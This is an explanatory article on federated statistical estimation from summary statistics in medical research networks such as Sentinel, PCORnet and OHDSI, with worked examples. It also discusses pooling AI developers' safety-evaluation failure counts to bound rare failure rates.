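# Federated estimation from summary statistics in medicine, and its use for pooling AI safety evaluations across developers

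## Estimating jointly from data that cannot be pooled

Federated estimation is a set of statistical methods for fitting one model to several organisations' data without gathering the data in one place. Each organisation computes totals, estimates or derivatives from its own records and shares only those. The methods come mostly from medicine, where privacy rules often keep patient records inside the hospital and many important outcomes are too rare for one hospital to study alone. Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, face a similar problem. Each tests its own models for dangerous behaviour, sees few failures or none, and has reasons to keep its prompts and transcripts from competitors.

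Transplant centres in Barcelona, Berlin, Graz and Vienna recruited 236 patients for a trial of whether early insulin prevents diabetes, a common complication of kidney transplantation. The natural measure is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of diabetes with insulin by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours insulin. But Barcelona recorded no diabetes among its insulin patients and Graz recorded none among its untreated ones, so neither could compute a usable ratio of its own. A weighted average of the other two centres' ratios was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval (a range built to capture the true value in 95% of repetitions) from 0.20 to 1.93. Because this interval includes 1, the result is no evidence of an effect. *Collaborative inference for treatment effect with distributed data-sharing management in multicenter studies* (Hu, Shi and Song, 2024) instead describes a method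 that passes summaries from centre to centre twice. The first pass builds a shared model of which patients received insulin, to correct for imbalances between the groups, and the second estimates the effect. This method gave a ratio of 0.37, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.93. The full records, which took three years to bring together, gave the same ratio, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.91.

In AI safety evaluations, a developer gives its model a set of evaluation items (prompts or tasks), and a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each response counts as a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model that fails once in a thousand trials has a 59% chance of showing no failures in a test of 520 prompts. A test of that size with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.57%. *Forecasting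 Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day once a model is in use. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, bounding a failure rate below one in a thousand at 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure. Six developers with 520 such trials each would have 3,120 between them.

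The parallel is imperfect because a developer can run its model again, whereas a hospital cannot produce more transplant patients. Some methods also let developers learn more from the same number of runs. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, steer the sampling towards partial responses that look likely to end in failure. It is harder to add variety to the prompts. Test writers often derive many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to these similarly. Under the correction that Kaur applies, 520 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts. Developers therefore probably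 stand to gain more from each other's different items and scenarios than from additional trials.

### A small example

Suppose three hospitals want to know how often a certain complication follows an operation.

| Site | Patients | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |
| B | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 1,300 | 3 | 0.23% |
| Together | 2,000 | 4 | 0.20% |

Each hospital is a *site*, a participant that keeps its own raw data. Each sends two *summary statistics*, its number of patients and its number of cases, to a *coordinator*, who adds them up and returns the result. One such cycle is a *round*. The transplant centres had no coordinator, since each passed its summaries to the next. The figure of 0.20% is an *estimate*, and the *estimand* is the quantity it is meant to measure. The estimand could be the risk at these three hospitals or the risk for everyone in the country who has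 the operation, and the table does not show which.

The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary across different random samples of patients. For a rate $p$ among $n$ patients it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, here about 0.10 percentage points, or half the estimate. An estimate from Site C alone would have a standard error of 0.13 points.

*Bias* is error that does not average out over repetitions. Suppose the coordinator had asked each site for the logarithm of its odds, a common scale for combining results. Site B saw no cases, so its value is minus infinity. If the coordinator drops it, 4 cases in 1,700 patients remain, or 0.24%. Dropping hospitals that saw no cases overstates the risk on average, and recruiting more hospitals of the same size does not fix this.

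Adding up the counts works for a reason that carries over to much harder problems. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the unknown quantity. A site with $k$ cases among $n$ patients contributes $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. If patients are independent, the sites' likelihoods multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\ell(p)=\sum_{j}\left[k_j\log p+(n_j-k_j)\log(1-p)\right]=4\log p+1996\log(1-p).$$

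This sum is largest at $p=4/2000$, the same estimate an analyst with all 2,000 records would reach. With more complex models, the log-likelihood is still a sum over sites, but the coordinator often cannot evaluate it at every parameter value from a short table. Each site must then send either an approximation of its part of the sum or the derivatives of that part at each value the coordinator proposes.

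The benchmark is the *pooled analysis*, which analyzes all the raw records in one place. A federated method is *lossless* if it gives the same result up to rounding, and *one-shot* if it needs a single round. The three-hospital count is both. When a method is not lossless, researchers measure how far its results are from the benchmark on data they can pool, usually simulated data. *ODACH* presents a one-shot method for survival data and tests it in a simulation of ten sites where 1% of patients had the event. The weighted average of site estimates differed from the pooled estimate by about 11% on average, while the one-shot method's error was negligible.

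### Clinical research networks

Hospitals and insurers rarely set up such an exchange for one study. Instead, they join a clinical research network, a standing arrangement with shared formats, contracts and software. Sentinel is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) network for monitoring the safety of medical products already on the market. Its partners are mostly insurers and health systems, and the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that about 138.7 million people are currently adding data. PCORnet, founded in 2013, draws each year on the health records of more than 50 million people from over 13,000 places of care, which PCORnet (2026) groups into eight member networks. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) is an open research community, and OHDSI (2026) counted 42 data sources from 31 organisations in its Evidence Network in May.

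A study begins with a protocol that defines the patients, the outcome and the comparison groups. Before the study runs, OHDSI's coordinators can use aggregate profiles of each database to see which sites have enough suitable patients. All three networks also require a common data model, an agreed layout and coding of records that lets the same program run at every site. Sentinel's partners must first run their data through software that checks more than 900 parameters, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

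When records cannot be pooled, each site can keep its own and run the analysis program locally. In Sentinel, the FDA submits a study design to an operations centre, which acts as coordinator. The centre sends code to the partners, who run it and return de-identified results, and the centre combines these for the FDA. PCORI (2014), the institute that funds PCORnet, described a similar process in which staff at every site review the program before running it and the output before releasing it. These reviews give each site a veto, but they also add staff work to every extra round.

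Sites can return very little data. In *Association Between Endometriosis and Autoimmune Thyroid Disease*, a study in the OHDSI format, each of 12 sites fitted its own Cox model, a regression for the time until an event. The researchers then pooled the 12 resulting log hazard ratios, which compare how quickly the event occurs in two groups. Combining site estimates in a weighted average is called *meta-analysis* and is common in such networks, but it can give biased results, especially for rare events, according to *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm*.

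Regulators act on results obtained this way. After a published case of dangerously low blood sugar in an infant who had taken nadolol, a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to measure how often children on beta-blockers develop the condition. It considered the result alongside other evidence and approved a change to the drugs' labels.

### The PDA programme

Privacy-Preserving Distributed Algorithms (PDA) is a family of methods that aims to come closer to the pooled analysis than meta-analysis does, while using few rounds. Many of the algorithms need two rounds, one to set starting values and one to combine results, and some need only one. *PDA in Action* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January, users had downloaded the software package more than 13,300 times since 2020, and researchers had applied the methods in more than 25 national and five international studies,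 with eight more under way. The number of studies is the better measure of use, since a download may not lead to an analysis.

Chen and colleagues, several of whom developed these algorithms, also set out ten principles for studies that use them. Before the analysis, the sites should write the protocol together and verify that each site's data suit the question. The analysis should protect the privacy of patients and sites, account for differences between sites, use methods of proven accuracy, work for a handful of sites or thousands, support further tasks such as predicting outcomes or comparing treatments, and run on software that institutions can adopt without much effort. The participants should also publish their code and protocol and interpret the findings jointly.

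Two details in these principles also matter outside medicine. First, the protocol must name both the unit that the model distinguishes and the unit that sends the summaries, because these can differ. For example, one health system may report for twenty hospitals that the model treats separately. Second, privacy extends to institutions. In a project that ranks hospitals by performance, only the coordinating centre sees the whole ranking, and each hospital learns only its own place. An AI developer asked to report failure rates alongside its rivals would presumably want the same privacy.

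### Estimation, training and the division of the data

The word "federated" is better known from federated learning, a machine learning technique in which many devices or institutions train one neural network. Each participant adjusts the network's weights on its own data, a coordinator averages the adjustments, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. The goal is a model that predicts well on new cases, so nobody needs to interpret individual weights or calculate their margins of error. In federated estimation, the goal is to estimate the parameter itself, such as the odds ratio in the insulin trial, and the estimate is of little use without its uncertainty.

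The difference affects which mathematics one can borrow. *Distributed Statistical Analyses*, by Camirand Lemyre, Lévesque and colleagues, points out that much of the theory comes from computing on data sets too large for one machine, where an engineer can split the data into similar parts. Hospitals can't divide their patients this way, and one clinic may see mainly older people. Such differences may leave the parameter estimates sound but still invalidate a confidence interval whose formula assumes identical parts. The reviewers extracted six approaches to generalised linear models, the class that includes linear and logistic regression, from 41 articles. All six assumed evenly sized, identically distributed sites, so the reviewers had to derive new procedures for uneven ones.

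The methods covered here are for horizontal partitions, in which sites hold the same variables on different people. Canadian provinces, for example, each hold the health records of their own residents. In a vertical partition, sites hold different variables on the same people, as when a hospital's pathology system has the tissue results and its finance system has the bills. Analysts must then match records person by person before they can relate variables held at different sites, which is a different technical problem with different privacy risks. Developers that each test their own models form a horizontal partition of trials. If a developer kept the transcripts and an outside grader kept the verdicts, the two would form a vertical partition. The methods for horizontal partitions also assume that no person or trial appears at two sites.

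### Recovering the pooled answer and wanting it

Researchers can determine whether a protocol recovers the pooled answer, either with a mathematical proof or by running both analyses on data they can pool. The four centres' records in the insulin trial contained evidence of an effect, but the meta-analysis failed to recover the pooled answer because its averaging left out two of the centres.

No protocol for exchanging summaries can ensure that the pooled estimate measures what researchers want to know. The FDA had judged Sentinel's main database, which is built on insurance claims, insufficient for studying whether SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, cause acute pancreatitis, because claims capture that illness poorly. Pooling every insurer's raw claims would not have fixed this. The Sentinel team instead used clinical records linked to claims and found an increase in risk unlikely.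 PCORnet is similarly limited because its records mainly describe people who have access to care.

For AI evaluations, this second question is harder. Kaur shows that a clean result limits the failure rate only for the kind of prompts tested. Without an assumption linking those prompts to real use, it sets no limit on failures in deployment. Combining developers' results adds another difficulty, because they test different models. The six developers' 3,120 clean trials bound the average of their models' failure rates at just under 0.1%. That bound would still allow one model to fail 0.57% of the time if the other five never failed, and the only direct evidence about that model would be its own 520 trials.

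## Methods that need one exchange of summaries

Adding up cases and patients across sites gives the exact pooled rate, because the likelihood depends on the data only through those two totals. Such totals are called *sufficient statistics*, and individual records cannot change an estimate based on them, provided the assumed model is right. Some regression models have sufficient statistics short enough to send in one message, so a single round loses no information. For other models, a coordinator with only one round has to approximate each site's likelihood, and the usual approximation is least accurate when outcomes are rare.

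### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a continuous outcome, such as days in hospital, as a weighted sum of predictors. Write $y$ for the list of outcomes and $X$ for the table of predictors, with one row per patient and a column of ones for the baseline. The standard estimate is the set of coefficients $\beta$ that minimises the sum of squared errors, which expands to

$$\sum_i (y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2 = y^\top y-2\beta^\top X^\top y+\beta^\top X^\top X\beta .$$

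The data enter only through $y^\top y$, $X^\top y$ and $X^\top X$. Each of these is a sum over patients, so the sites' versions add up to the pooled version. The coordinator adds them and solves

$$\hat\beta=\Big(\sum_k X_k^\top X_k\Big)^{-1}\sum_k X_k^\top y_k .$$

Suppose two hospitals want to know how length of stay depends on the number of chronic conditions a patient has. Hospital 1 has three patients with 0, 1 and 2 conditions, who stayed 3, 2 and 5 days. Hospital 2 has three patients with 2, 3 and 4 conditions, who stayed 7, 10 and 9 days. With $x$ for conditions and $y$ for days, they send these totals:

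| Total | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| $\sum x$ | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| $\sum x^2$ | 5 | 29 | 34 |
| $\sum y$ | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| $\sum xy$ | 12 | 80 | 92 |
| $\sum y^2$ | 38 | 230 | 268 |

The coordinator solves two equations, $6\beta_0+12\beta_1=36$ and $12\beta_0+34\beta_1=92$, and gets a baseline of 2 days plus 2 more days for each condition. The squared errors sum to $268-2\cdot36-2\cdot92=12$. Dividing by $6-2$ gives an error variance of 3, which yields a standard error of 0.55 for the slope. An analyst with all six records would get the same numbers. Each hospital sends only six totals, however many patients it has.

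The recovered pooled slope may still be misleading. Within each hospital, one more condition is associated with only one more day of stay. The pooled slope is twice as steep because Hospital 2's patients have more conditions and also stay longer. If Hospital 2 discharges similar patients later, the pooled slope of 2 partly reflects its discharge policy. The coordinator can examine this without a second round because it receives each hospital's totals separately. It can fit a separate baseline for each hospital, which reduces the slope to 1.

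The sites have to agree on the variables in advance. If the coordinator later suspects the relationship is curved and wants to add $x^2$ as a predictor, it needs $\sum x^3$, $\sum x^4$ and $\sum x^2y$, which the sites didn't send. It also can't plot the errors to look for an outlier or a typing mistake.

Hospitals may find it easier to send means, covariances and the sample size, which are familiar quantities. Limpoco, Faes and Hens (2024), in *Linear Mixed Modeling of Federated Data*, show that these carry the same information as the matrices. The coordinator generates artificial records with exactly those means and covariances and analyzes them with ordinary software. The individual artificial records don't resemble real patients, but together they give the same estimates as the real records. Limpoco and colleagues demonstrated the method on 15,068 patient records from 70 clinics of a children's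 hospital.

### Linear mixed models

A linear mixed model is a compromise between one shared baseline and a completely separate baseline for each hospital. Each hospital's baseline differs from a common value by an amount that follows a normal distribution, and the width of that distribution is estimated from the data. Other coefficients can vary between hospitals in the same way.

Patients in one hospital share its departure from the common baseline, so their outcomes are correlated. This correlation appears to rule out short summaries, because the likelihood then contains a matrix with a row and a column for every patient. The matrix depends on the unknown variances, so the coordinator must invert it again for every value of them it tries.

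Luo, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *DLMM as a lossless one-shot algorithm*, found a way around this with two standard matrix identities. The simplest case, in which only the baseline varies, is enough to see why it works. Let $\theta$ be the variance between hospitals divided by the variance among patients within a hospital, and let $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\beta$ be the prediction error for patient $i$ before any allowance for the hospital. The large matrix enters the likelihood in two places, and for a hospital with $n_k$ patients these reduce to

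$$\sum_i r_i^2-\frac{\theta}{1+n_k\theta}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log(1+n_k\theta).$$

The coordinator can compute both $\sum r_i^2$ and $\sum r_i$ from the totals in the table above for any $\beta$, so it can search over $\beta$ and $\theta$ without contacting the sites again. When several coefficients vary, the same identities replace the matrix that has a row per patient with one that has a row per varying coefficient. Sites send the same totals as for linear regression, but the coordinator has to keep each site's totals separate, so it can't use cryptography that reveals only their sum.

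Luo and colleagues tested the method on 47,756 COVID-19 patients from 538 hospitals. One insurer held all of the records, so they could also run a pooled analysis, which gave identical coefficients, standard errors and variances. They then applied the method to 120,609 patients from 11 data sources in the United States, Spain and South Korea, whose records could not be pooled. Men stayed in hospital 0.58 days longer than women, and patients admitted in the third quarter of 2020 stayed 6.26 days less than those admitted in the first.

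That second study also had data problems that an exact algorithm can't fix. The researchers estimated that 14% of the insurer's data overlapped with other databases, so the study probably counted some patients twice. The sources also defined a COVID-19 admission in different ways. The method suits studies with a modest number of predictors, because the matrix each site sends grows with the square of that number.

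### Logistic regression and tables of counts

Many medical outcomes are yes or no, as are most verdicts in AI safety evaluations. The usual model is logistic regression, in which the log odds of the outcome are a weighted sum of the predictors. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for a case and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\beta)=\beta^\top X^\top y-\sum_i\log\!\left(1+e^{x_i^\top\beta}\right).$$

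The first term needs only $X^\top y$, as before. In the second, each patient's predictors appear with $\beta$ inside a logarithm, so the data cannot be separated from the coefficients as they can by squaring the errors in linear regression. Expanding the logarithm as a power series would require infinitely many sums, of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on, so in general no fixed list of totals lets the coordinator evaluate the likelihood at every $\beta$.

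The exception is when the predictors take only a few values. Patients with identical predictors contribute identical terms, so the coordinator needs to know only how many there are of each kind and how many of those are cases. If combination $j$ of the predictors has $c_j$ patients and $s_j$ cases, then

$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_j\left[s_j\,x_j^\top\beta-c_j\log\!\left(1+e^{x_j^\top\beta}\right)\right],$$

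which is exact. Nine yes-or-no predictors allow at most 512 combinations, and each further one doubles the number. A continuous predictor such as age in days could give every patient a separate row, so sites first have to sort ages into bands. Developers' evaluation results would fit this form if they sorted evaluation items into agreed categories, such as the type of harm and the language of the prompt.

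*Unlocking Efficiency in Real-world Collaborative Studies* (Tong, Reps and colleagues, 2024) builds on such tables with a method called COLA-GLMM, which also lets baselines vary between hospitals. Fitting that model to pooled records requires an integral with no simple solution, which analysts often replace with an approximation called penalised quasi-likelihood. COLA-GLMM is lossless in the sense that it gives the same result as this approximation on pooled records. The researchers simulated eight sites of 500 to 50,000 patients with nine yes-or-no risk factors. In a presentation of the work, Tong (2025) showed two coefficients from this simulation, −0.4014 and 0.4058, which matched the pooled analysis to every digit.

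The estimates are no longer exact when sites hide small counts, as many must. In a simulation where sites did not disclose counts from 1 to 10, one coefficient was −0.3030 instead of −0.3100 and another was 0.1060 instead of 0.0980. Those errors are small, but the risk factors were common, with prevalences of 10% to 60%. In a study of deaths among COVID-19 patients in eight databases, Tong and colleagues followed the network's rule and entered every count below 5 as 3, so a cell with one death was recorded as having three. When an outcome is rare, most cells that contain any cases have counts this small.

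### Averaging site estimates

Without a short exact summary, the simplest option is for each site to fit its own model and send the result. Suppose site $k$ sends an estimate $\hat\theta_k$ with standard error $s_k$. Inverse-variance meta-analysis gives each estimate a weight of $w_k=1/s_k^2$ and computes

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_k w_k\hat\theta_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k}} .$$

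A site whose standard error is half as large gets four times the weight. The weighted average is also the peak of the summed log-likelihoods if each site $k$'s log-likelihood is a parabola with its peak at $\hat\theta_k$ and a curvature of $1/s_k^2$. In large samples, log-likelihoods are close to parabolas near their peak, which is why meta-analysis often works well.

In the two-hospital example, both sites report a slope of 1, so any weighted average is also 1, while the pooled analysis gives 2. The results differ because each site fitted its own baseline, whereas the pooled analysis used a shared one. Meta-analysis gives the same slope as a pooled model with separate baselines, which is arguably the better model here. The difference is therefore an error only if the researchers wanted the model with a shared baseline.

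Small samples cause a different kind of error. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, analysed the plain average of estimates from $K$ sites with $n$ records each. They proved that, apart from smaller terms, its expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{C_1}{nK}+\frac{C_2}{n^2},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the problem. The first term shrinks as the total number of records grows, at the same rate as the error of the pooled analysis. The second term comes from bias within each site, and because it does not contain $K$, adding sites has no effect on it. As long as there are fewer sites than records per site, the first term sets the rate. The proof assumes that all sites sample the same population, in equal numbers, and that the likelihood is smooth and curved around its peak.

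Suppose each site has 1,000 patients, the true risk is 1%, and each site sends its log odds. These are about 0.05 too low on average, because the logarithm is steeper at low counts, so a count below the expected number shifts the log odds more than a count equally far above it. With 40 sites, the standard error of the plain average is also about 0.05. Adding more sites reduces the standard error further but not the bias. With inverse-variance weights, the average is instead about 0.05 too high, because sites that happen to see more cases calculate smaller standard errors and so receive more weight.

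Zhang and colleagues also propose a correction that still takes one round. Each site repeats its analysis on a random fraction $r$ of its records. The bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so estimates from the smaller samples have about $1/r$ times as much. If $\bar\theta_1$ is the average of the full-sample estimates and $\bar\theta_2$ is the average of the smaller-sample estimates, most of the bias cancels in $(\bar\theta_1-r\bar\theta_2)/(1-r)$, and the second term of the bound falls to the order of $1/n^3$.

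For rare outcomes, the number of cases per site is a better guide to whether averaging is safe than the number of records, which can mislead. The constants in the bound grow as the likelihood flattens, and the likelihood is very flat when there are few cases. The insulin trial had four centres with an average of 59 patients each, far more records per site than sites, yet averaging still lost half the centres. The subsampling correction does not help, since a random fraction of a site with two cases may well contain none.

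### Rare outcomes and empty cells

When a study compares a treated group with an untreated group, each site has a table of four counts: the cases and non-cases in each group. The log odds ratio has a variance of about $1/a+1/b+1/c+1/d$, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the four counts. If any count is zero, the odds ratio is zero, infinite or undefined, and the variance is infinite.

A traditional fix for zero counts is to add 0.5 to every cell. Consider a site with 100 treated and 1,000 untreated patients and no cases in either group. After the correction, its odds ratio is $(0.5/100.5)/(0.5/1000.5)$, or about 10, which suggests that treatment is very harmful. One such site has a large standard error, so it has little effect on a pooled estimate. But the inverse-variance average of twenty identical sites is still 10, with a 95% interval from 4 to 24, even though none of their 22,000 patients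 had the outcome. This happens because the correction adds half a case to each group regardless of its size, which raises the rate more in the smaller group.

The alternative, dropping sites with empty cells, discards evidence. If a site has no cases among many treated patients and several among the untreated, its data give no usable ratio but still make a large harmful effect unlikely.

Schuemie, Chen and colleagues measured the damage for Cox models in *Combining Cox Regressions Across a Heterogeneous Distributed Research Network* (2021). Empty cells occur even in very large networks. The paper cites an earlier study of angioedema, a dangerous swelling, that drew on ten databases with over 300 million patients. About 350,000 exposures to the two drugs studied yielded 125 cases, and several databases had none.

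Their simulations varied the share of patients treated, the true hazard ratio, the number and size of sites, and the number of risk groups within a site. One set of 540 scenarios assumed the same effect at every site, and a second set of 216 included some in which the effect varied between sites. They ran each scenario 1,000 times. The parabola used in ordinary meta-analysis gave more biased estimates as the treated and untreated groups became more unequal in size. Its 95% intervals also contained the true value too rarely, and this worsened with more sites because adding sites narrows the interval without removing the bias.

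### Sending the shape of the likelihood

When a parabola fits a site's log-likelihood curve poorly, the site can send a more accurate description of the curve. Schuemie and colleagues had each site calculate its log-likelihood at 1,000 hazard ratios between 0.1 and 10. The coordinator adds the sites' curves point by point and finds the peak of the total. If a site had no events among its treated patients, its curve keeps rising as the hazard ratio falls, so it has no peak and the site can't produce an estimate alone. Its curve can still be included, because the total has a peak as long as other sites had events among their treated patients.

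They also tried a more compact description, a parabola with an adjustment for skewness:

$$\log f(\beta)=-\frac{(\beta-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{\gamma(\beta-\mu)} .$$

Each site sends the values of $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ that best fit its curve. In the simulations with a common effect, the average bias in the log hazard ratio was 0.013 for this function and 0.000 for the grid, and the intervals from both contained the true value about 95% of the time.

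The researchers had direct access to four insurance databases, so they could also compare the methods with a pooled analysis of real records. They looked at three comparisons of antidepressants. A hazard ratio above 1 means more events with the first drug in each comparison.

| Comparison | Pooled analysis | Inverse-variance average | Three-number curve | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amitriptyline vs citalopram, liver injury | 1.59 (0.91–2.70) | 1.77 (1.01–3.11) | 1.60 (0.90–2.72) | 1.59 (0.91–2.69) |
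| Nortriptyline vs duloxetine, liver injury | 0.84 (0.28–2.06) | 0.81 (0.25–2.60) | 0.83 (0.28–2.05) | 0.84 (0.28–2.05) |
| Nortriptyline vs venlafaxine, decreased libido | 0.76 (0.55–1.03) | 0.83 (0.61–1.14) | 0.76 (0.55–1.03) | 0.76 (0.56–1.02) |

In the first comparison, the ordinary average produced an interval that excluded 1, which could have led to a safety warning about amitriptyline that the pooled records do not support. All four databases had events in this comparison, so the error comes from low counts alone. In the other two comparisons, the average omitted two of the four databases because they had empty cells.

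The grid describes only one parameter at a time, and a grid over two would need a million points. Schuemie and colleagues avoid the larger grid by having each site first group patients with a similar estimated probability of receiving the drug. This adjusts for the other variables locally and leaves a single effect to estimate.

For plain yes-or-no outcomes, sites can avoid approximation by sending the four counts. *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (2026) describes *one-stage* meta-analysis, which models the raw counts from every site together without first calculating an effect for each site. Empty cells then need no correction. In a one-stage model with a separate baseline for each site, the twenty sites without cases would correctly contribute no information about the odds ratio.

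Models with several parameters need another approach. Montagnani, Coolen and Jonker (2026), in *An Accurate and Privacy-Preserving Single-Communication Federated Inference Algorithm*, start from the multi-parameter version of inverse-variance averaging. Each site sends its estimates $\hat\theta_k$ and its *information matrix* $I_k$, the negative second derivative of its log-likelihood, which shows how sharply its data pin the parameters down. The coordinator calculates

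$$\hat\theta=\Big(\sum_k I_k\Big)^{-1}\sum_k I_k\hat\theta_k .$$

This approach still treats each log-likelihood as a parabola, now in several dimensions. The new estimator adds the third derivatives, which capture skewness. A model with $d$ parameters has $d^3$ of these, so a model with five parameters has 125.

The researchers tested both versions on the records of 371 trauma patients from three hospitals, which had 49, 106 and 216 patients. They kept the patients' age, sex, injury severity and level of consciousness, used a logistic model to simulate which patients died, assigned patients to hospitals at random and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean squared distance from the pooled coefficients was 0.0125 with the parabola and 0.0034 with the third derivatives, which means the typical error in a log odds ratio fell from about 0.11 to 0.06.

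The improvement was smaller when the researchers split the same patients among more sites. With twelve sites, some with as few as 20 patients, the mean squared distance was 0.2285 with the parabola and 0.1592 with the new method. A value of 0.1592 means a typical error of 0.40, enough to turn an odds ratio of 1 into 1.5. The skewed approximation was also badly wrong occasionally. The coordinator can catch many of these errors by using the older method's estimate whenever the new one falls outside the older method's 95% interval. This rule reduced the mean squared distance for twelve sites to 0.1353.

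The test conditions suited the method in two ways. Random assignment removed any systematic differences between hospitals, which the method assumes are absent. The death rate was also around 30%, so about six deaths would be expected even at a site with 20 patients. Both versions expand the likelihood around each site's own estimate, so neither can be used where an empty cell makes that estimate infinite. A Bayesian version would keep the estimates finite by combining the data with a prior distribution, but the results at small sites would then depend partly on the prior.

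### Different variables at different sites

All of these methods are for horizontal partitions. In a vertical partition, where each site holds different variables on the same people, no site can calculate even a local estimate, because none has all the variables in the model. Camirand Lemyre, Domingue and colleagues (2026), in *VALORIS*, describe a one-round method for logistic regression in this setting.

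The method first adds a very small penalty on large coefficients, which ensures that the best coefficients are always a weighted sum of the patients' rows of predictors. The fit then depends on the predictors only through the inner products of pairs of patients' rows. These products add up across sites, so each site calculates a matrix of them from its own variables and sends it to the site that holds the outcome. That site adds the matrices, solves the problem and sends each other site what that site needs to compute the coefficients of its own variables, without sharing the outcomes themselves.

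The penalty makes the estimates slightly different from those of an ordinary logistic regression, but the sites can make the difference as small as their computers' numerical precision allows. In data on 97 children with chronic kidney disease, where one system held clinical variables and another held blood measurements, the largest difference in any coefficient or standard error was 0.00009. When the researchers treated three modules of the MIMIC-IV hospital database as separate sites, with 11 predictors of death among 13,677 patients, the largest difference was 0.00016.

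VALORIS assumes that the sites have already matched their records, so that row 1 is the same person everywhere. It guarantees that nobody can work out an individual's data with certainty from the quantities the sites exchange. This requires participants to follow the protocol and at least one continuous variable to be held outside the site that might try to work out the data. The site with the outcomes must also run a check before it replies, and all the tests passed.

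The method is also consistent with the rule that logistic regression has no short exact summary, because its matrix of products between patients is large, with a row and a column for each patient. In the MIMIC-IV test, the matrix had about 187 million entries, nearly half of them duplicates. Sites with the same variables on different people could not add such matrices together, because their rows would refer to different patients.

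## Methods that reach the pooled answer over several rounds

When predictors are continuous, logistic regression has no short exact summary, so a coordinator limited to one round has to approximate. More rounds let it avoid the approximation. The coordinator proposes values for the coefficients, each site calculates the slope and curvature of its log-likelihood at those values, and the coordinator uses the totals to propose better values. About six rounds are often enough to match the pooled analysis more precisely than practical use requires.

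### Newton's method across sites

Analysts who hold all the records usually fit a logistic regression with Newton's method. They start from a guess, draw the parabola that matches the log-likelihood's slope and curvature there, move to the parabola's peak and repeat. The slope is the *score vector* $U$, the first derivative of the log-likelihood, which shows which way to move the coefficients. The curvature is the information matrix $I$, which determines how far to move them. If $p_i$ is the probability of the outcome that the current coefficients imply for patient $i$, site $k$ calculates

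$$U_k(\beta)=\sum_i x_i\,(y_i-p_i),\qquad I_k(\beta)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

The coordinator adds the sites' versions and updates the coefficients:

$$\beta^{(t+1)}=\beta^{(t)}+\Big(\sum_k I_k(\beta^{(t)})\Big)^{-1}\sum_k U_k(\beta^{(t)}).$$

It then sends $\beta^{(t+1)}$ back to the sites for the next round. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Grid Binary LOgistic REgression (GLORE)*, turned this into a working method for hospitals. For a model with nine predictors and a baseline, each site sends a score vector of ten numbers and a matrix with 55 distinct entries per round, however many patients it has.

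The method is lossless because the pooled log-likelihood is a sum over sites, so its derivatives are the sums of the sites' derivatives. Camirand Lemyre and colleagues point out that a federated and a pooled analysis that start from the same values also agree at every step. The inverse of the last total information matrix gives the pooled standard errors.

Inverse-variance meta-analysis also adds up parabolas, but each site fits its parabola at the peak of its own log-likelihood. In Newton's method, all sites fit theirs at the same proposed value and refit them every round. A site with no cases can therefore contribute fully, because it can calculate a score and an information matrix at any proposed value.

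### Two hospitals with different rates

Suppose one hospital has 30 events among 100 patients and another has 10 among 400. The model has no predictors, only a baseline $\beta$, the log odds of the event. A site's score is its observed number of events minus the number expected at the current rate. The coordinator starts at $\beta = 0$, which means a rate of 50%.

| Round | Current $\beta$ | Rate | Score, smaller hospital | Score, larger hospital | Total information | New $\beta$ |
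|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | −20.0 | −190.0 | 125.0 | −1.68 |
| 2 | −1.68 | 15.7% | 14.3 | −52.8 | 66.2 | −2.26 |
| 3 | −2.26 | 9.4% | 20.6 | −27.7 | 42.7 | −2.43 |
| 4 | −2.43 | 8.1% | 21.9 | −22.4 | 37.2 | −2.44 |

The final value corresponds to a rate of 8.0%, or 40 events in 500 patients. The error falls from 0.76 after the first round to 0.18, 0.013 and 0.00007 in the next three. Near the solution, each error is about 0.4 times the square of the one before, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles every round. The error falls faster because the parabola fits the log-likelihood more closely as the steps get shorter.

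The inverse-variance average of the two hospitals' log odds gives a rate of 14.9%. This is much higher than the pooled rate because the smaller hospital has more events and therefore a smaller standard error, so it gets 68% of the weight with only a fifth of the patients. Camirand Lemyre and colleagues also describe a method that starts from an average of site estimates and makes a single Newton update. In large samples from similar sites, the remaining error is small compared with the standard error. In this example, one update from the inverse-variance average gives 9.2%, so the coordinator would need more rounds.

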